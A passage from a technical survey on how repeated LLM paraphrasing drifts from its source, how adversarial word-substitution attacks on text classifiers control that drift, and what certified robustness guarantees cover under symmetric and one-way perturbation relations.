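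The example they print, an essay in praise of Australia, shows a change of meaning that such a measure could easily miss. Here is how one claim in it develops:

| Round | What the text says about Australia |
|---|---|
| Source | "is the best country in the world" |
| 1 | "stands out as the best country in the world" |
| 2 | "is considered the best country in the world" |
| 3 | "is often regarded as the best country in the world" |
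| 4 | "is often viewed as one of the best countries globally" |
| 5 | "is often regarded as one of the best countries in the world" |
| 6 | "is frequently seen as one of the best countries globally" |
| 7 | "is often regarded as one of the best countries in the world" |

By round 5, the claim is about other people's opinions, and Australia is described as only one of several good countries. Someone who thinks Canada is better could accept this sentence but not the source. The phrase is identical in rounds 5 and 7, so the cycle repeats the weaker claim.

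Repeated paraphrasing may not restore the original wording of even a very short sentence. Geng and colleagues had two models repeatedly rephrase "We begin with a prologue" with greedy decoding. Qwen2.5-7B alternated between "begin" and "start", so the source returned every second round. Llama-3.1-8B wrote "The story commences with a prologue", then "The narrative begins with a prologue", and alternated between these two for the remaining rounds shown. Both sentences are about a story, though the source could introduce a lecture or a concert. The model added that detail in the first round and kept it in the next five.

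### New sentences under random sampling

Geng and colleagues compared greedy decoding with random sampling on the opening sentences of 450 book summaries, film scripts and news articles. Four models each reworded every sentence 50 times in succession. With greedy decoding, the chains typically stopped changing or entered a short cycle after a few steps. With sampling, they kept producing new sentences for much longer.

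To see whether the sampled chains would eventually settle, they ran GPT-4o-mini for 500 rounds at a temperature of 0.7:

| Measure | Film scripts | Book summaries | News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of different sentences in 50 rounds | 24.1 | 24.2 | 30.7 |
| Average number of different sentences in 500 rounds | 104.2 | 105.6 | 162.8 |
| Chains with at most three different sentences in the last 50 rounds | 7.3% | 11.3% | 5.3% |
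| Chains with a completely new sentence in the last 50 rounds | 67.3% | 66.0% | 76.0% |

This can be consistent with the cycles that Wang and colleagues found even at high temperatures, because the two groups compare sentences differently. Geng and colleagues count two sentences as different if a single character differs, whereas edit distance treats them as nearly the same. A chain can therefore alternate between two groups of similar sentences while still producing new wordings. Wang and colleagues also kept the most probable of ten candidates, which probably made their procedure more like greedy decoding. Neither the number of different sentences nor the periodicity score measures how much of the source's meaning is left.

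For each long chain, Geng and colleagues also estimated a table of transition probabilities like the one for the three wordings. They kept the sentences that recurred most, about ten per chain, and merged all the others into one state. They fitted the table to the first half of the chain and used the table's long-run frequencies to predict the second half. These predictions were worse than those made by reusing the frequencies from the first half, so they conclude that the chains had not settled after 500 rounds.

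The merging may also be part of the cause. In the fitted tables, differences between starting points shrink by roughly 30% to 40% per round, compared with 20% in the three-wording chain. If the tables were accurate, the chains would have settled within a few dozen rounds. The tables are probably inaccurate because the merged state treats all the rarer sentences as interchangeable.

### How repeated rewriting loses information

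Counting facts shows more directly what a chain loses. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had small language models translate English texts of 100 to 200 words into another language and back, up to 100 times. One news item originally reported that a lorry driver was fined after his load of slabs wrote off a passing car. After ten round trips through Thai, it reported that a bus had been fined $50,000, and after a hundred, that a small car had received $50,000 in compensation.

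The factuality score comes from splitting each output into individual claims and having the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet check them against the original. Because the check runs only from output to original, it penalises claims that the original does not support, but a text that leaves things out can keep a high score.

Factuality fell for every language, slowly through French, German and Dutch and fastest through Thai. It fell most when each round passed through four languages in random order, with the translations split between two models. After ten rounds, or 50 translations, the average score was 0.054 out of 1. After a hundred rounds it was 0.04, so nearly all of the loss came in the first ten.

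The effect of temperature fits the contrast between greedy decoding and random sampling. When Llama-3.1-8B repeatedly translated text through French at a temperature near zero, factuality dropped slightly in the first two rounds and then stabilised. At a temperature of 1, it fell fastest and kept falling. Mistakes from the first two rounds remain even after factuality stabilises. Instructing the model not to add, omit or change any detail reduced the losses.

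Mohamed and colleagues also tried rephrasing 30 news articles within English. They told the models to preserve the full meaning, but factuality declined steadily and had not clearly levelled off after 100 rounds.

*When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (Perez, Kovač and colleagues, 2024) tracked the toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length of texts in chains of the same kind. The texts tended to move towards particular levels, called attractors, and the pull was stronger for toxicity than for length. An attractor for positivity could affect a classifier that labels statements as favourable or unfavourable, because unfavourable texts might gradually become favourable.

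Repeated rewriting can also change how certain a text sounds. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) examined five successive rewrites and found that these distortions built up on every combination of task and dataset. For one Claude 4.5 model, the share of cases in which a judging model found no clear difference fell steadily, while for gpt-5.4-nano it stayed about the same. The title refers to a cautious claim becoming definite, but the claim about Australia became less certain, so the direction probably depends on the text and the model.

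### What the label needs and what the text loses

How much a loss of information matters depends on the task. In *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs*, Liu, Soni and Nguyen (2026) had language models rephrase hospital notes five times in succession. After each round, they trained and tested new programs on the rephrased notes. Programs that predicted whether a patient would return to hospital within 30 days stayed about equally accurate throughout. Programs that assigned diagnosis codes, choosing from about 8,000, got worse over the five rounds, sometimes by a large margin, though their performance never collapsed suddenly.

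A fact check of notes that had been rephrased only once helps explain the difference. In a small sample, 90.3% of the claims in Llama-3.1-8B's versions followed from the originals, but only 58.7% of the claims in the originals followed from the rephrased versions. For notes of more than 2,000 words, the figures were 90.4% and 30.9%. The rephrased notes were therefore closer to summaries than to strict paraphrases. Notes can lose many details and still show roughly how ill the patient is, but a diagnosis code may depend on a single detail.

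Splitting the long notes into pieces of about 150 words and rephrasing each separately raised the share of original claims that survived to 79.4%. It also lowered the share of supported claims from 90.4% to 86.8%, because the model sometimes made up context when the real context was in another piece.

Liu and colleagues trained a new predictor after every round of rephrasing, so each one could adapt to the new style. The steady readmission predictions therefore show that the rephrased notes still contained the information needed for the prediction, but they do not show robustness in the usual sense. A predictor trained only on the original notes might have done worse on the rephrased ones.

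### Repeated editing of documents

In their main experiment, Laban and colleagues test whether 19 language models can reverse their own edits to written documents from 52 professional fields. In one task, a model splits an organisation's accounts into separate files by expense category, then merges them back into one file in date order. Each task and its reversal make one round trip, and the experiment chains ten round trips together.

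The score reflects meaning more closely than cosine similarity does. A program extracts the contents of each document and compares them with those of the original. In a recipe, changing 200 grams of butter to 800 lowers the score sharply, but writing 0.2 kilograms instead of 200 grams does not.

The next table compares the measured scores with an extrapolation that assumes each round trip loses the same share of what is left as the first did.

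| Model | Score after 1 round trip | Extrapolated to 10 | Measured after 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 72.2 | 80.9 |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 55.6 | 71.5 |
| GPT 5 | 91.5 | 41.1 | 48.3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 39.4 | 64.1 |

All four did better than the extrapolation, but by very different amounts. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 scored nearly the same after one round trip but almost 16 points apart after ten, so a short test would not have shown the difference. In a longer experiment with four OpenAI models, the losses slowed but did not stop. GPT 5.4, the strongest of the four, had fallen to 58.7 after 50 round trips.

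Newer models lose much less than older ones. The tested version of GPT 4o, which is 16 months older than the tested version of GPT 5.4, scored only 14.7 after ten round trips. Most other experiments on repeated rewriting used small models or models from the time of GPT 4o, so they may overstate how much current models lose.

The averages decline smoothly, but individual documents usually do not. About 80% of the total loss came from single round trips in which a document lost at least 10 points, and between these drops a document often stayed almost unchanged. By the end, 38.1% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs and 55.2% of GPT 5.4's had included at least one such drop. The claim about Australia, by contrast, weakened a little at a time.

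The kind of damage also differed between models. Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the strongest mostly kept the items but got them wrong. After a deletion, the text can still follow from the original, but a wrong detail can contradict it.

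## Conditioning on the source, in training and in checking

When a program repeatedly rewords its own output, each step works only from the previous text, so a detail lost in one step is missing from then on. Keeping the source available can help. Researchers can train a generator to start from the clean original every time, and the program can check each rewording against the source instead of the previous text.

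### Three ways of pairing pictures

To test how much the starting picture matters, Wong and Kolter trained three versions of their generator on the corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures. The first always received the clean original and had to produce a corrupted version. The second learned from random pairs drawn from the original and its corrupted versions. The third learned only from pairs of corrupted versions.

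| Training pairs | Radius ε | Encoder error | Optimised error | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean original to corrupted version | 28 | 0.005 | 0.006 | 69 |
| Random, originals included | 34 | 0.019 | 0.010 | 161 |
| Corrupted versions only | 28 | 0.019 | 0.007 | 183 |

Both errors measure how closely the generator can match a real altered picture. For the encoder error, the encoder computes a code from the input picture and the altered one. For the optimised error, a 50-step search for a better code starts from the encoder's code. The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how much the code adds to what the prior network can predict from the input picture alone.

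Without a clean starting picture, the encoder error almost quadruples and the KL divergence more than doubles. But the optimised errors of 0.006 and 0.007 are too close to separate the clean pairs from the corrupted-only pairs. With clean originals, the error rose from 0.005 to 0.006 during the search, even though the search should never end with a worse code than it started with. It moves in steps of ε/20, or 1.4 for this generator, so it may have overshot a good starting code. The radius is largest for the random pairs, probably because that generator has to produce originals as well as corrupted versions, as Wong and Kolter suggest.

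Wong and Kolter say every measure is substantially lower with clean originals. This is too strong, because the corrupted-only generator has the same radius and the same overapproximation error (0.17). Their advice to condition on the clean picture when it is known is still sound. If they tested each generator on its own kind of pair, some of the gap reflects a harder task rather than poorer learning, but the task is harder because the original is missing.

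The divergence is probably higher because corruption only goes one way. If the generator starts from a sharp photograph of a dog, the code only has to describe the corruption. If it starts from a blurred photograph and has to produce a high-contrast one, the code must also supply the fine detail that the blur removed.

### Why distance from the original is informative

Starting from the original also gives code length a consistent meaning. The finding that each type of corruption occupies its own range of code lengths comes from the generator trained on clean originals. Suppose, in a simplified example, that the clean picture is at 0 on a single scale, JPEG compression at 1, fog at 4 and snow at 5. JPEG compression is the nearest corruption to the clean picture and snow the farthest, but snow is only 1 away from the foggy picture, while JPEG compression is 3 away. A generator that may start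 from any of these pictures cannot give each corruption a fixed distance, so reducing its radius would not remove particular types.

The measured code lengths fit this explanation. With clean originals, the middle half of the lengths runs from 2.7 to 10.2, a ratio of almost 4. With corrupted pictures only, it runs from 7.9 to 13.5, a ratio of 1.7. The ratios are a better comparison than the lengths themselves because each generator has its own scale.

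### Scenes with no original

Some image datasets have no unaltered originals. For changes of lighting, Wong and Kolter used a dataset by Lukas Murmann and colleagues of about a thousand scenes, each photographed under 25 lightings. None of the 25 is the unaltered version, so they trained the generator on random pairs of photographs of the same scene. At the lowest resolution, it reached an optimised error of 0.006 and a KL divergence of 66, with a radius of 17. These figures are close to those for corruptions with clean originals, but the images and the network are different, so the similarity does not show that the original is unnecessary.

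Two photographs of the same room, one in morning light and one in evening light, are the closest image counterpart to a pair of paraphrases. They are equally good pictures of the room, just as "Most patients tolerated the drug well" and "The majority of patients tolerated the drug well" are equally good statements of one result. Neither pair consists of an original and an altered copy.

Wong and Kolter still needed a baseline for their robustness tests, in which a program labels the material, such as fabric or plastic, at each point of a picture. They picked a lighting angle that looked neutral and trained one program on it alone. Its accuracy was 37.2% across the test lightings and 14.9% under the worst lighting an attacker could find within the full radius. Training on all the lightings raised these figures to 45.2% and 27.1%, while training against an attacker gave 41.7% and 35.4%. The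 neutral angle was a convenient choice, and another researcher could reasonably have picked a different one.

At the full radius, some of the attacker's pictures had dark shadows that began to hide objects. Relighting the real room would reveal the objects, but a program with only the dark photograph would have to guess what was there. So a relation that is symmetric between photographs of a known scene can lose information when a program works from a single photograph.

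### What sibling pairs teach

Two altered versions of the same source, neither made from the other, are a sibling pair. Training on such pairs teaches a symmetric relation even if the alteration itself is one-way. Let p(x) be the probability of choosing x as the source, and k(a|x) the probability that the alteration turns x into a. If a and b arise independently from the same source, the probability of the pair (a, b) is

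P(a, b) = Σₓ p(x) k(a|x) k(b|x).

Exchanging a and b leaves the sum unchanged, so the pair (b, a) is just as likely.

Blurring can turn a slightly blurred photograph of a dog into a heavily blurred version of the same photograph, but never the reverse. The training data contains both orders equally often, so in half the cases the generator has to learn to sharpen. Heavy blur can also turn a dog and a truck into the same grey picture. If that picture is paired with a clear dog in one example and a clear truck in another, the generator learns that both are acceptable versions of it. Pairs that always start from a clean original do not teach the generator to turn the grey picture into a clear one, because the grey picture is never the input.

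The learned set may be asymmetric even though the data are symmetric. As with paraphrases found through translation, the step from a rare version to a common one is more likely than the step back, so a probability cut-off can allow the first step but exclude the second.

Siblings can also lie twice as far apart as either lies from the source. By the triangle inequality, if a and b are each within r of x, then

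d(a, b) ≤ d(a, x) + d(x, b) ≤ 2r.

Suppose a threat model allows a picture's brightness to change by at most 20. A source with a brightness of 100 can have versions at 80 and 120, which are 40 apart. A generator that receives only the version at 120 cannot determine whether the source was at 100 or 140. To cover the allowed versions of both, its set must run from 80 to 160. But if the source was at 100, the picture at 160 differs from it by 60, three times the limit.

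Captions have the same problem. One person might describe the dog photograph as "A brown dog on a lawn" and another as "A dog out in the sunshine". Both captions are true of the picture, but neither implies the other. Going from picture to caption is one-way because the caption leaves out most of what the picture shows, while the relation between the two captions is symmetric. A generator trained on such pairs learns to drop the lawn and add the sunshine. If it later rewrites "A brown dog on a lawn" this way for a photograph taken at dusk, the new caption will be false.

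The Finnish subtitle pairs in the Turku corpus are siblings too, which may be one reason so many of them have extra details on one side or are paraphrases only in context. Given the picture or the original line, a program can check each added detail, but from the two texts alone it cannot tell whether the first writer left a detail out or somebody invented it.

### Comparing with the previous text or with the source

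The source can also serve as a reference after training. Let x₀ be the source of a chain and x₁, x₂, …, xₙ the successive rewordings, and let d be a measure of difference that obeys the triangle inequality. A program that compares each text with the previous one enforces

d(xᵢ₋₁, xᵢ) ≤ r, which guarantees only d(x₀, xₙ) ≤ nr.

A program that compares each text with the source enforces

d(x₀, xᵢ) ≤ r, which guarantees d(x₀, xₙ) ≤ r.

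Checking each paraphrase against the source limits how far it can drift from the source, however long the chain is. With a cosine threshold of 0.9, four steps checked only against the previous sentence can turn the sentence vector by up to 103°, while checks against the source keep it within 25.8°. Two accepted paraphrases can still be up to 51.7° apart because each is compared with the source and not with the other.

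If only the final wording matters, comparing it once with the source is enough. A careful reader who saw "Most patients tolerated the drug well" and "The drug is safe" side by side would reject the second as a paraphrase of the first, even if each intermediate step seemed plausible.

The choice of reference matters when the check tolerates small differences, but not when the relation is transitive, as it is when every step only drops details.

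### Word substitution and drift

The difference between the two references became a practical issue in attacks that replace words with near-synonyms. Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, used a genetic algorithm, which improves a population of candidate texts over several rounds. Each round combines pairs of promising texts and then changes one word in each result. To choose the replacement, the algorithm

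1. finds the eight nearest neighbours of the selected word in a space of word vectors, and discards any farther away than 0.5;
2. keeps the four that best fit the surrounding words, according to a language model;
3. picks the one that pushes the classifier furthest towards the wrong label.

The vectors are "counter-fitted", which means that their makers adjusted them to bring synonyms together and push antonyms apart.

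The input to this procedure can be a text that the algorithm has already changed, and the limit of 0.5 applies to the distance from the current word. In a hypothetical example, "good" becomes "decent", then "adequate", then "mediocre", and each step covers a distance of 0.4 in the same direction. Every replacement is within the limit, but "mediocre" is 1.2 away from "good". Over 20 rounds, a word could in theory move by as much as 10.

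Repeated changes to one word need not be rare. The film reviews in the experiment had at most 100 words. With 20 uniformly random choices from 100 words, the chance of picking some word more than once is about 87%, although successful attacks often needed fewer rounds. Alzantot and colleagues also capped the share of words that could change at 20% for reviews, but if a cap only counts words that differ from the original, it does not prevent repeated changes to the same word.

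The attack fooled the review classifier in 97% of cases. Twenty volunteers then judged whether 100 of the altered reviews were positive or negative, and 92.3% of their answers matched the original label. So any change in meaning seldom reversed a review's overall opinion, but this is weaker evidence that the meaning itself survived.

In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) asked raters directly whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The genetic attack averaged 2.70 and TextFooler, a later word-substitution attack, averaged 3.28, both well below the minimum of 4 that Morris and colleagues propose. The two studies used different samples, but together they suggest that the genetic attack usually preserved the label and often changed the meaning.

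### Fixing the allowed words in advance

Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, identified the drift and changed the rules to prevent it. They objected that the same word could change several times, and that changing one word could allow or forbid changes to others, which made the set of possible attacks hard to define. In their version, the original sentence determines a list S(x, i) of allowed words for each position i, and the attacker may change each word only once. The perturbation set is then

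S(x) = {x̃ : x̃ᵢ ∈ S(x, i) for every position i}.

For the median film review, this set contains 10³¹ allowed versions, and the largest set contains 10²⁷¹. But every version has a fixed relation to the source, so it is possible to prove something about all of them at once.

The lists limit changes to each word but not to the sentence as a whole, so the attacker can change every word that has an alternative, and many small changes can add up in a single step. As part of 15 changes to one review, the attack turned "The creature looked very cheesy" into "The creature seemed supremely dorky". Each new word is close to the one it replaced, but the sentence sounds noticeably different.

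Jia and colleagues also tested what would happen without a fixed source, by treating all neighbouring words as the same word (the transitive closure of the neighbour relation). Of the 50,000 words in the vocabulary, 19,122 fell into a single group that included "good", "excellent", "bad" and "terrible", even though the makers of the word vectors had pushed antonyms apart. A classifier that gave every word in this group the same representation could not tell praise from criticism. Among the other words, 79% had no neighbours.

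A chain of neighbour links therefore joins "good" to "bad", but an attacker may not be able to follow it, because some nearest-neighbour links may run only one way. The nearest neighbours of an isolated farmhouse may live in the village, while each villager has eight closer neighbours there. *SAFER* (2020), a method for proving robustness to word substitutions, avoids the problem by assuming that every word appears in the synonym lists of all its synonyms. Someone who builds the lists from nearest neighbours would have to add the missing links or remove the one-way ones to satisfy this assumption.

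### Choosing the reference in software

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *TextAttack*, turned the choice of reference into a setting. TextAttack is a library that rebuilds published attacks from shared parts, and many of its checks have an option called `compare_against_original`. If the option is on, the check compares a new text with the source. If it is off, the check compares it with the text before the latest change. The published settings for three attacks are as follows:

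| Attack | Compared with the source | Compared with the previous text |
|---|---|---|
| Alzantot and colleagues' genetic attack | Share of words changed (at most 20%) | Word distance, fit with the context |
| BAE | Part of speech, sentence similarity (at least 0.936) | – |
| BERT-Attack | Share of words changed (at most 40%), sentence similarity (at least 0.2) | – |

Unlike the original genetic attack, the library's version also forbids changing a word twice. Any word the attacker replaces is therefore still the one from the source, which removes most of the danger of measuring word distances from the previous text. The choice of reference text still matters when checking whether a new word fits its context, because the surrounding words may have changed.

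For their benchmark, Morris and colleagues ran Jia and colleagues' faster version of the genetic attack, which compares the fit with the original. They call this comparison stricter and expected fewer attacks to succeed. On film reviews the success rate was 73.0%, against the 97% that Alzantot and colleagues had reported. The drop cannot be attributed to the reference alone, because the ban on repeated changes, the language model and the attacked classifier also differed.

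A comparison with the source is only as strict as its threshold. BAE's similarity threshold of 0.936 allows an angle of about 21° between the source and paraphrase vectors, while BERT-Attack's threshold of 0.2 allows about 78°. Four steps of 19°, each checked only against the previous sentence, would end at most 76° from the source, which is still within BERT-Attack's limit.

Some attacks still limit how far a substitute can be from the original word. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) presents a new genetic attack and describes a closely related one that takes the ten closest synonyms of each word and caps their distance from the original at 0.5.

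### Requiring an exact match

Language models can now reword a whole question at once, and a simple exact check can protect the most important details. To test whether models solve school mathematics problems or remember the answers, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, had Gemini-2.5-Flash reword problems in 11 languages. They instructed it to keep every number and formula and not to add or remove conditions, people, objects or units. A program then checked that each number appeared equally often in the original and the new version, in any order. If any did not, Gemini reworded the original again.

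Having the same numbers is an equivalence relation, so this check cannot drift, whichever text serves as the reference. Starting every new attempt from the original, rather than from the previous attempt, also prevents errors in other parts of the question from accumulating.

As a further test, Liu and colleagues had Gemini solve the original and reworded problems. Its two answers agreed in 87% to 100% of cases, depending on the language and the set of problems, and often in more than 95%. When they instead changed one number in a problem, the answer stayed the same in only 4% to 16% of cases. This is evidence that the rewordings preserved the problems' meaning, but Gemini also wrote them, so it might overlook its own mistakes. Gemini answered each version only once, so some of the disagreements may come from errors in solving the problems rather than in rewording them.

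The number check misses changes in meaning that leave the numbers the same. "Anna has 3 apples and Ben has 5" contains the same numbers as "Anna has 5 apples and Ben has 3", and "61 of 100 patients tolerated the drug" contains the same numbers as "61 of 100 patients did not tolerate the drug". The check also doesn't help with a sentence like "Most patients tolerated the drug well", which has no numbers to compare.

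### Changes that the measure misses

Comparing with the source limits only the measured difference. If a negated sentence scores as high as the contradictory answers that Hoche and colleagues tested, it passes a cosine threshold of 0.9 in a single step, and changing the reference will not exclude it.

TextAttack's versions of BAE and BERT-Attack both use the language model BERT to propose words that fit a gap in a sentence. In "Most patients tolerated the drug ___", both "well" and "poorly" fit. If the original word was "well", BERT-Attack would accept "poorly" unless the new sentence's similarity to the original fell below 0.2. BAE has a much higher threshold, but it compares stretches of 15 words and skips shorter texts, so it would not check this six-word sentence. The part-of-speech check would not reject the swap either, because both words are adverbs. If BERT proposed "poorly" and the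 classifier correctly changed its answer to "unfavourable", the attack would count that as an error.

Attacks that can add words have even more ways to reverse a sentence's meaning. CLARE, another attack that uses a language model, can insert words as well as replace them, so it can add "never" before "tolerated" in one step.

Even without a negation, a replacement can fit the wrong sense of a word. In an example from Morris and colleagues, TextFooler changed the description of a film from a "surprisingly romantic ride" to a "surprisingly sappy motorbike". The change passed TextFooler's checks on word distance, part of speech and sentence similarity. When Morris and colleagues raised the similarity thresholds to match human judgements and added a grammar checker, the attack's success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%.

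People can also miss such changes if the question is vague. Morris and colleagues warn that, when asked whether two sentences are "similar", people may say yes because only a few words differ, and recommend asking whether the meaning is the same. An automatic check for whether the source and paraphrase entail each other is closer to that question than cosine similarity is.

### When the source is unknown

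A program can compare a text with the source only if it has the source. When a sender's model polishes a message and the recipient's model shortens it, each may compare its output with the text it received, but the second receives only the polished version. If both allow a difference of r, the final message can differ from the original by up to 2r, and with n programs the limit is nr. Passing the original message along with each new version would restore the limit of r.

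If the source is lost but several of its versions survive, they can narrow down what it was. In the earlier example, a picture's brightness may differ from the source's by at most 20. If one version survives at 118, the source was between 98 and 138, so another version could be anywhere from 78 to 158. If a second survives at 85, the source was also between 65 and 105. Together they place the source between 98 and 105, and any other version between 78 and 125.

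The 25 lightings of a scene, or several captions of one picture, could help in the same way. A detail in every caption probably comes from the picture, while a detail in only one may be a correct observation or an invention. The versions need to be independent, because if every later caption is a rewording of the first, they will all repeat its mistakes.

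## What a robustness claim covers under each kind of relation

If every known attack fails to fool a classifier, a better attack may still succeed. A certificate settles the matter for one input. It is a proof that the classifier h gives the same label to every member of the input's perturbation set:

h(x′) = h(x) for every x′ in S(x).

The proof does not use the correct label. If h classifies the dog photograph and every allowed foggy version of it as a truck, the certificate is valid even though the classification is wrong. To show that h is robust at x, one must therefore have a certificate and know that h(x) is correct.

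### Around the data or around every input

Robustness claims usually concern labelled data, meaning that h gives the correct label to every member of S(x) for each photograph x in a test set. A stronger claim would be that h is constant over S(x) for every possible input x, including pictures that nobody has taken.

The stronger claim, that h is constant around every input, is nearly always too strong. Let x₀, x₁, …, xₙ be a chain of inputs where the relation holds in at least one direction between each input and the next. If the claim is true, then h(x₀) = h(x₁), h(x₁) = h(x₂), and so on, so h(x₀) = h(xₙ), and the classifier must give the same label to all inputs connected by a chain.

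Under the pixel threat model, a chain of allowed changes connects any two photographs of the same size, so h would have to give them all the same label. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) makes the same point about distances in general. Unless a model is degenerate, some inputs lie arbitrarily close to the boundary between two labels, and the model's label cannot be constant around those inputs.

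If the threat model allows blur of any strength, constancy also forces h to give the same label to a photograph of a cat and a photograph of a dog with the same average colour. No chain of blurs leads from one clean photograph to the other, but enough blur turns both into the same plain grey picture. Constancy therefore gives h(cat) = h(grey) and h(dog) = h(grey), and because equality is symmetric, h(cat) = h(dog). Roughly speaking, h can use only the average colour of a photograph.

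Unlimited word deletion is worse than the pixel threat model. Deletion can reduce every sentence to the empty sentence, so a robust classifier must give all sentences the same label. The chain between any two sentences has only two steps, compared with up to 32 in the pixel threat model.

The usual claim about labelled data avoids this because the pictures in the middle of a chain are not in the dataset. Under the pixel threat model, h must correctly classify every picture within 8 of the dog or the truck, but it can change its answer somewhere in between.

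### Overlapping perturbation sets

Even robustness at the data points is impossible if two perturbation sets with different labels overlap. If S(cat) and S(dog) both contain the grey picture, a robust h would have to label it both cat and dog. If the two sources are equally likely and an attacker always sends the grey picture, h is right at most half the time.

If no such sets overlap, a classifier can be robust at every data point by giving each altered version the label of its source, though training may not produce that classifier.

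For a threat model based on distance, Leino and colleagues prove that if h is constant within ε of two points and gives them different labels, the points are more than 2ε apart. Otherwise the point halfway between them would be within ε of both and would have to get both labels. With pixel changes of up to 8, this only prevents h from being robust at two photographs with different labels if they differ by at most 16 in every pixel value. Photographs of a dog and a truck are rarely that similar.

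Two pictures can have overlapping sets of blurred versions even when the clean pictures are far apart. For example, one-pixel stripes alternating between values of 98 and 158 differ by 60 at every pixel from the same stripes shifted sideways by one pixel. A blur with σ = 1 turns both patterns into the same grey, so no classifier can be robust to this blur and also tell the two patterns apart.

Text has the same problem. If the threat model allows deleting one word, "Most patients tolerated the drug well" and "Few patients tolerated the drug well" can both become "patients tolerated the drug well". A strong recommendation and a lukewarm one can also become the same text if the threat model allows an ambiguous paraphrase that fits both.

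### Letting the classifier abstain

Leino and colleagues give the classifier an extra output, ⊥, which means that it assigns no label. They treat two outputs as compatible if they are equal or at least one is ⊥. A classifier is globally robust if its outputs are compatible for every two inputs within ε of each other.

Compatibility is a tolerance relation, and it is not transitive. "Dog" is compatible with ⊥ (abstention), and ⊥ with "truck", but "dog" is not compatible with "truck". The proof about chains relied on the transitivity of equality, so it fails when a chain passes through an abstention. A classifier can therefore use several labels if it abstains in a band at least ε wide between their regions.

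To decide when to abstain, Leino and colleagues limit how fast the network's scores can change. Let yᵢ be the score of class i, j the class with the highest score, and Kᵢ an upper bound on how much yᵢ changes per unit of distance. The score for abstaining is

y_⊥ = max {yᵢ + (Kᵢ + Kⱼ)ε}, taken over all classes i other than j.

The winner must score more than y_⊥ to stay ahead if its own score falls and a rival's rises as much as possible. Suppose "truck" scores 2, both bounds are 0.1 and ε is 8. Then y_⊥ is 2 + 0.2 × 8 = 3.6. If "dog" scores 5, the classifier answers "dog", but if "dog" scores 3, it abstains. Leino and colleagues prove that whenever this classifier chooses a class for an input, the original classifier gives the same answer for every input within ε of that one.

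A classifier that always abstains is globally robust too, so global robustness alone is not a useful target. Leino and colleagues also measure how many test images get an answer that is both correct and certified. On handwritten digits, 63% of test images did at a radius of 1.58, which they describe as large.

If a classifier abstains on the blurred grey picture, as it can on the ambiguous recommendation, it can label the clean cat and the clean dog correctly. But an attacker can then force an abstention by blurring a clean picture. This may be acceptable if a person checks the difficult cases, but it is a weakness if the attacker only wants to stop the system from working.

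### Certifying a received input

A deployed system usually receives an altered input x′ without the source x, so it can compute a certificate for S(x′) but not for S(x).

If the relation is symmetric, the source x belongs to S(x′), so a certificate at x′ guarantees that h(x′) = h(x). The classifier can then be wrong about x′ only if it is also wrong about x. The share of received inputs that are certified but misclassified therefore cannot exceed the classifier's error rate on the sources, whatever the attacker does. If h is right about 95% of clean pictures, at most 5% of received pictures can be both certified and misclassified.

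A certificate at one paraphrase of a sentence may not cover another paraphrase of the same sentence, because the two may be two steps apart. If both paraphrases have certificates, their labels must agree, because both certified sets contain the source sentence. If only one has a certificate, the other may get a different label.

Under a one-way relation, the certificate covers only further alterations to the input the system receives. If that input is a picture blurred with σ = 1, and the threat model allows blur of up to σ = 1, the certificate covers total blur from 1 to 1.41 but not the clean picture. If the classifier labels the clean picture a dog and everything in that range a truck, the certificate is still valid, but the limit on the error rate no longer holds.

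Deleting a word has the same effect. Suppose the system receives "patients tolerated the drug well" and labels it favourable, and gives the same label to every sentence made by deleting one more word. The system is then certified robust to one further deletion, but the original sentence may have been "Few patients tolerated the drug well", which is unfavourable.

| Relation | Does a certificate at the received input cover the source? | Which other versions of the source does it cover? |
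|---|---|---|
| Pixel ball with radius 8 | Yes | Those within 8 of the received picture |
| Strict equivalence | Yes | All |
| Paraphrase as people judge it | Usually | Those that also paraphrase the received sentence |
| Blur of up to σ = 1, received at σ = 1 | No | None |
| Unlimited blur | No | Those with more blur |
| Deletion of one word | No | None |

The entry for paraphrase is "usually" because some accepted paraphrases drop a detail, and a strict threat model might not allow the step that adds it back.

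### The set of possible sources

To cover the source under a one-way relation, a certificate has to look backwards. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2021), in *Transductive Robust Learning Guarantees*, define the inverse set, which contains every input that could have produced the received one:

S⁻¹(x′) = {x : x′ ∈ S(x)}.

If h gives x′ and every member of S⁻¹(x′) the same label, it must also give the source that label. For a symmetric relation, S⁻¹(x′) and S(x′) are identical, so an ordinary certificate is enough. For blur, the inverse set contains the received picture and sharper ones. For the deletion of one word, the inverse set of "patients tolerated the drug well" contains both "most patients tolerated the drug well" and "few patients tolerated the drug well". A classifier that labels these two correctly is not constant over the set, so no certificate exists. This is the right outcome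 because the received sentence does not determine the source's label.

A program could answer only when all possible source images have the same label, and otherwise abstain. If the amount of blur is unlimited, blurring an image further can only enlarge its set of possible sources. More blur could therefore change the program's output from "dog" to an abstention, but not from "dog" to "cat" or from an abstention back to "dog".

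Montasser and colleagues use inverse sets to train classifiers. Their method receives n labelled examples and n unlabelled test inputs, and an attacker may have altered all of them. From a fixed class H of classifiers, it picks one that is correct on the labelled examples and constant over the inverse set of every input. The method never sees the sources, but the chosen classifier gives each of them the same label as its altered version. The average error on the test inputs is then at most

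VC(H) · log(2n) / n,

where VC(H), the VC dimension, is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Doubling the number of examples therefore roughly halves the bound.

The guarantee requires H to contain a classifier robust to a larger relation, which links any two sources that share an altered version. If the original relation is a ball of radius 8, the larger one is a ball of radius 16. If no classifier in H is perfectly robust to the larger relation, the bound is weaker and includes twice the lowest error any classifier in H can reach.

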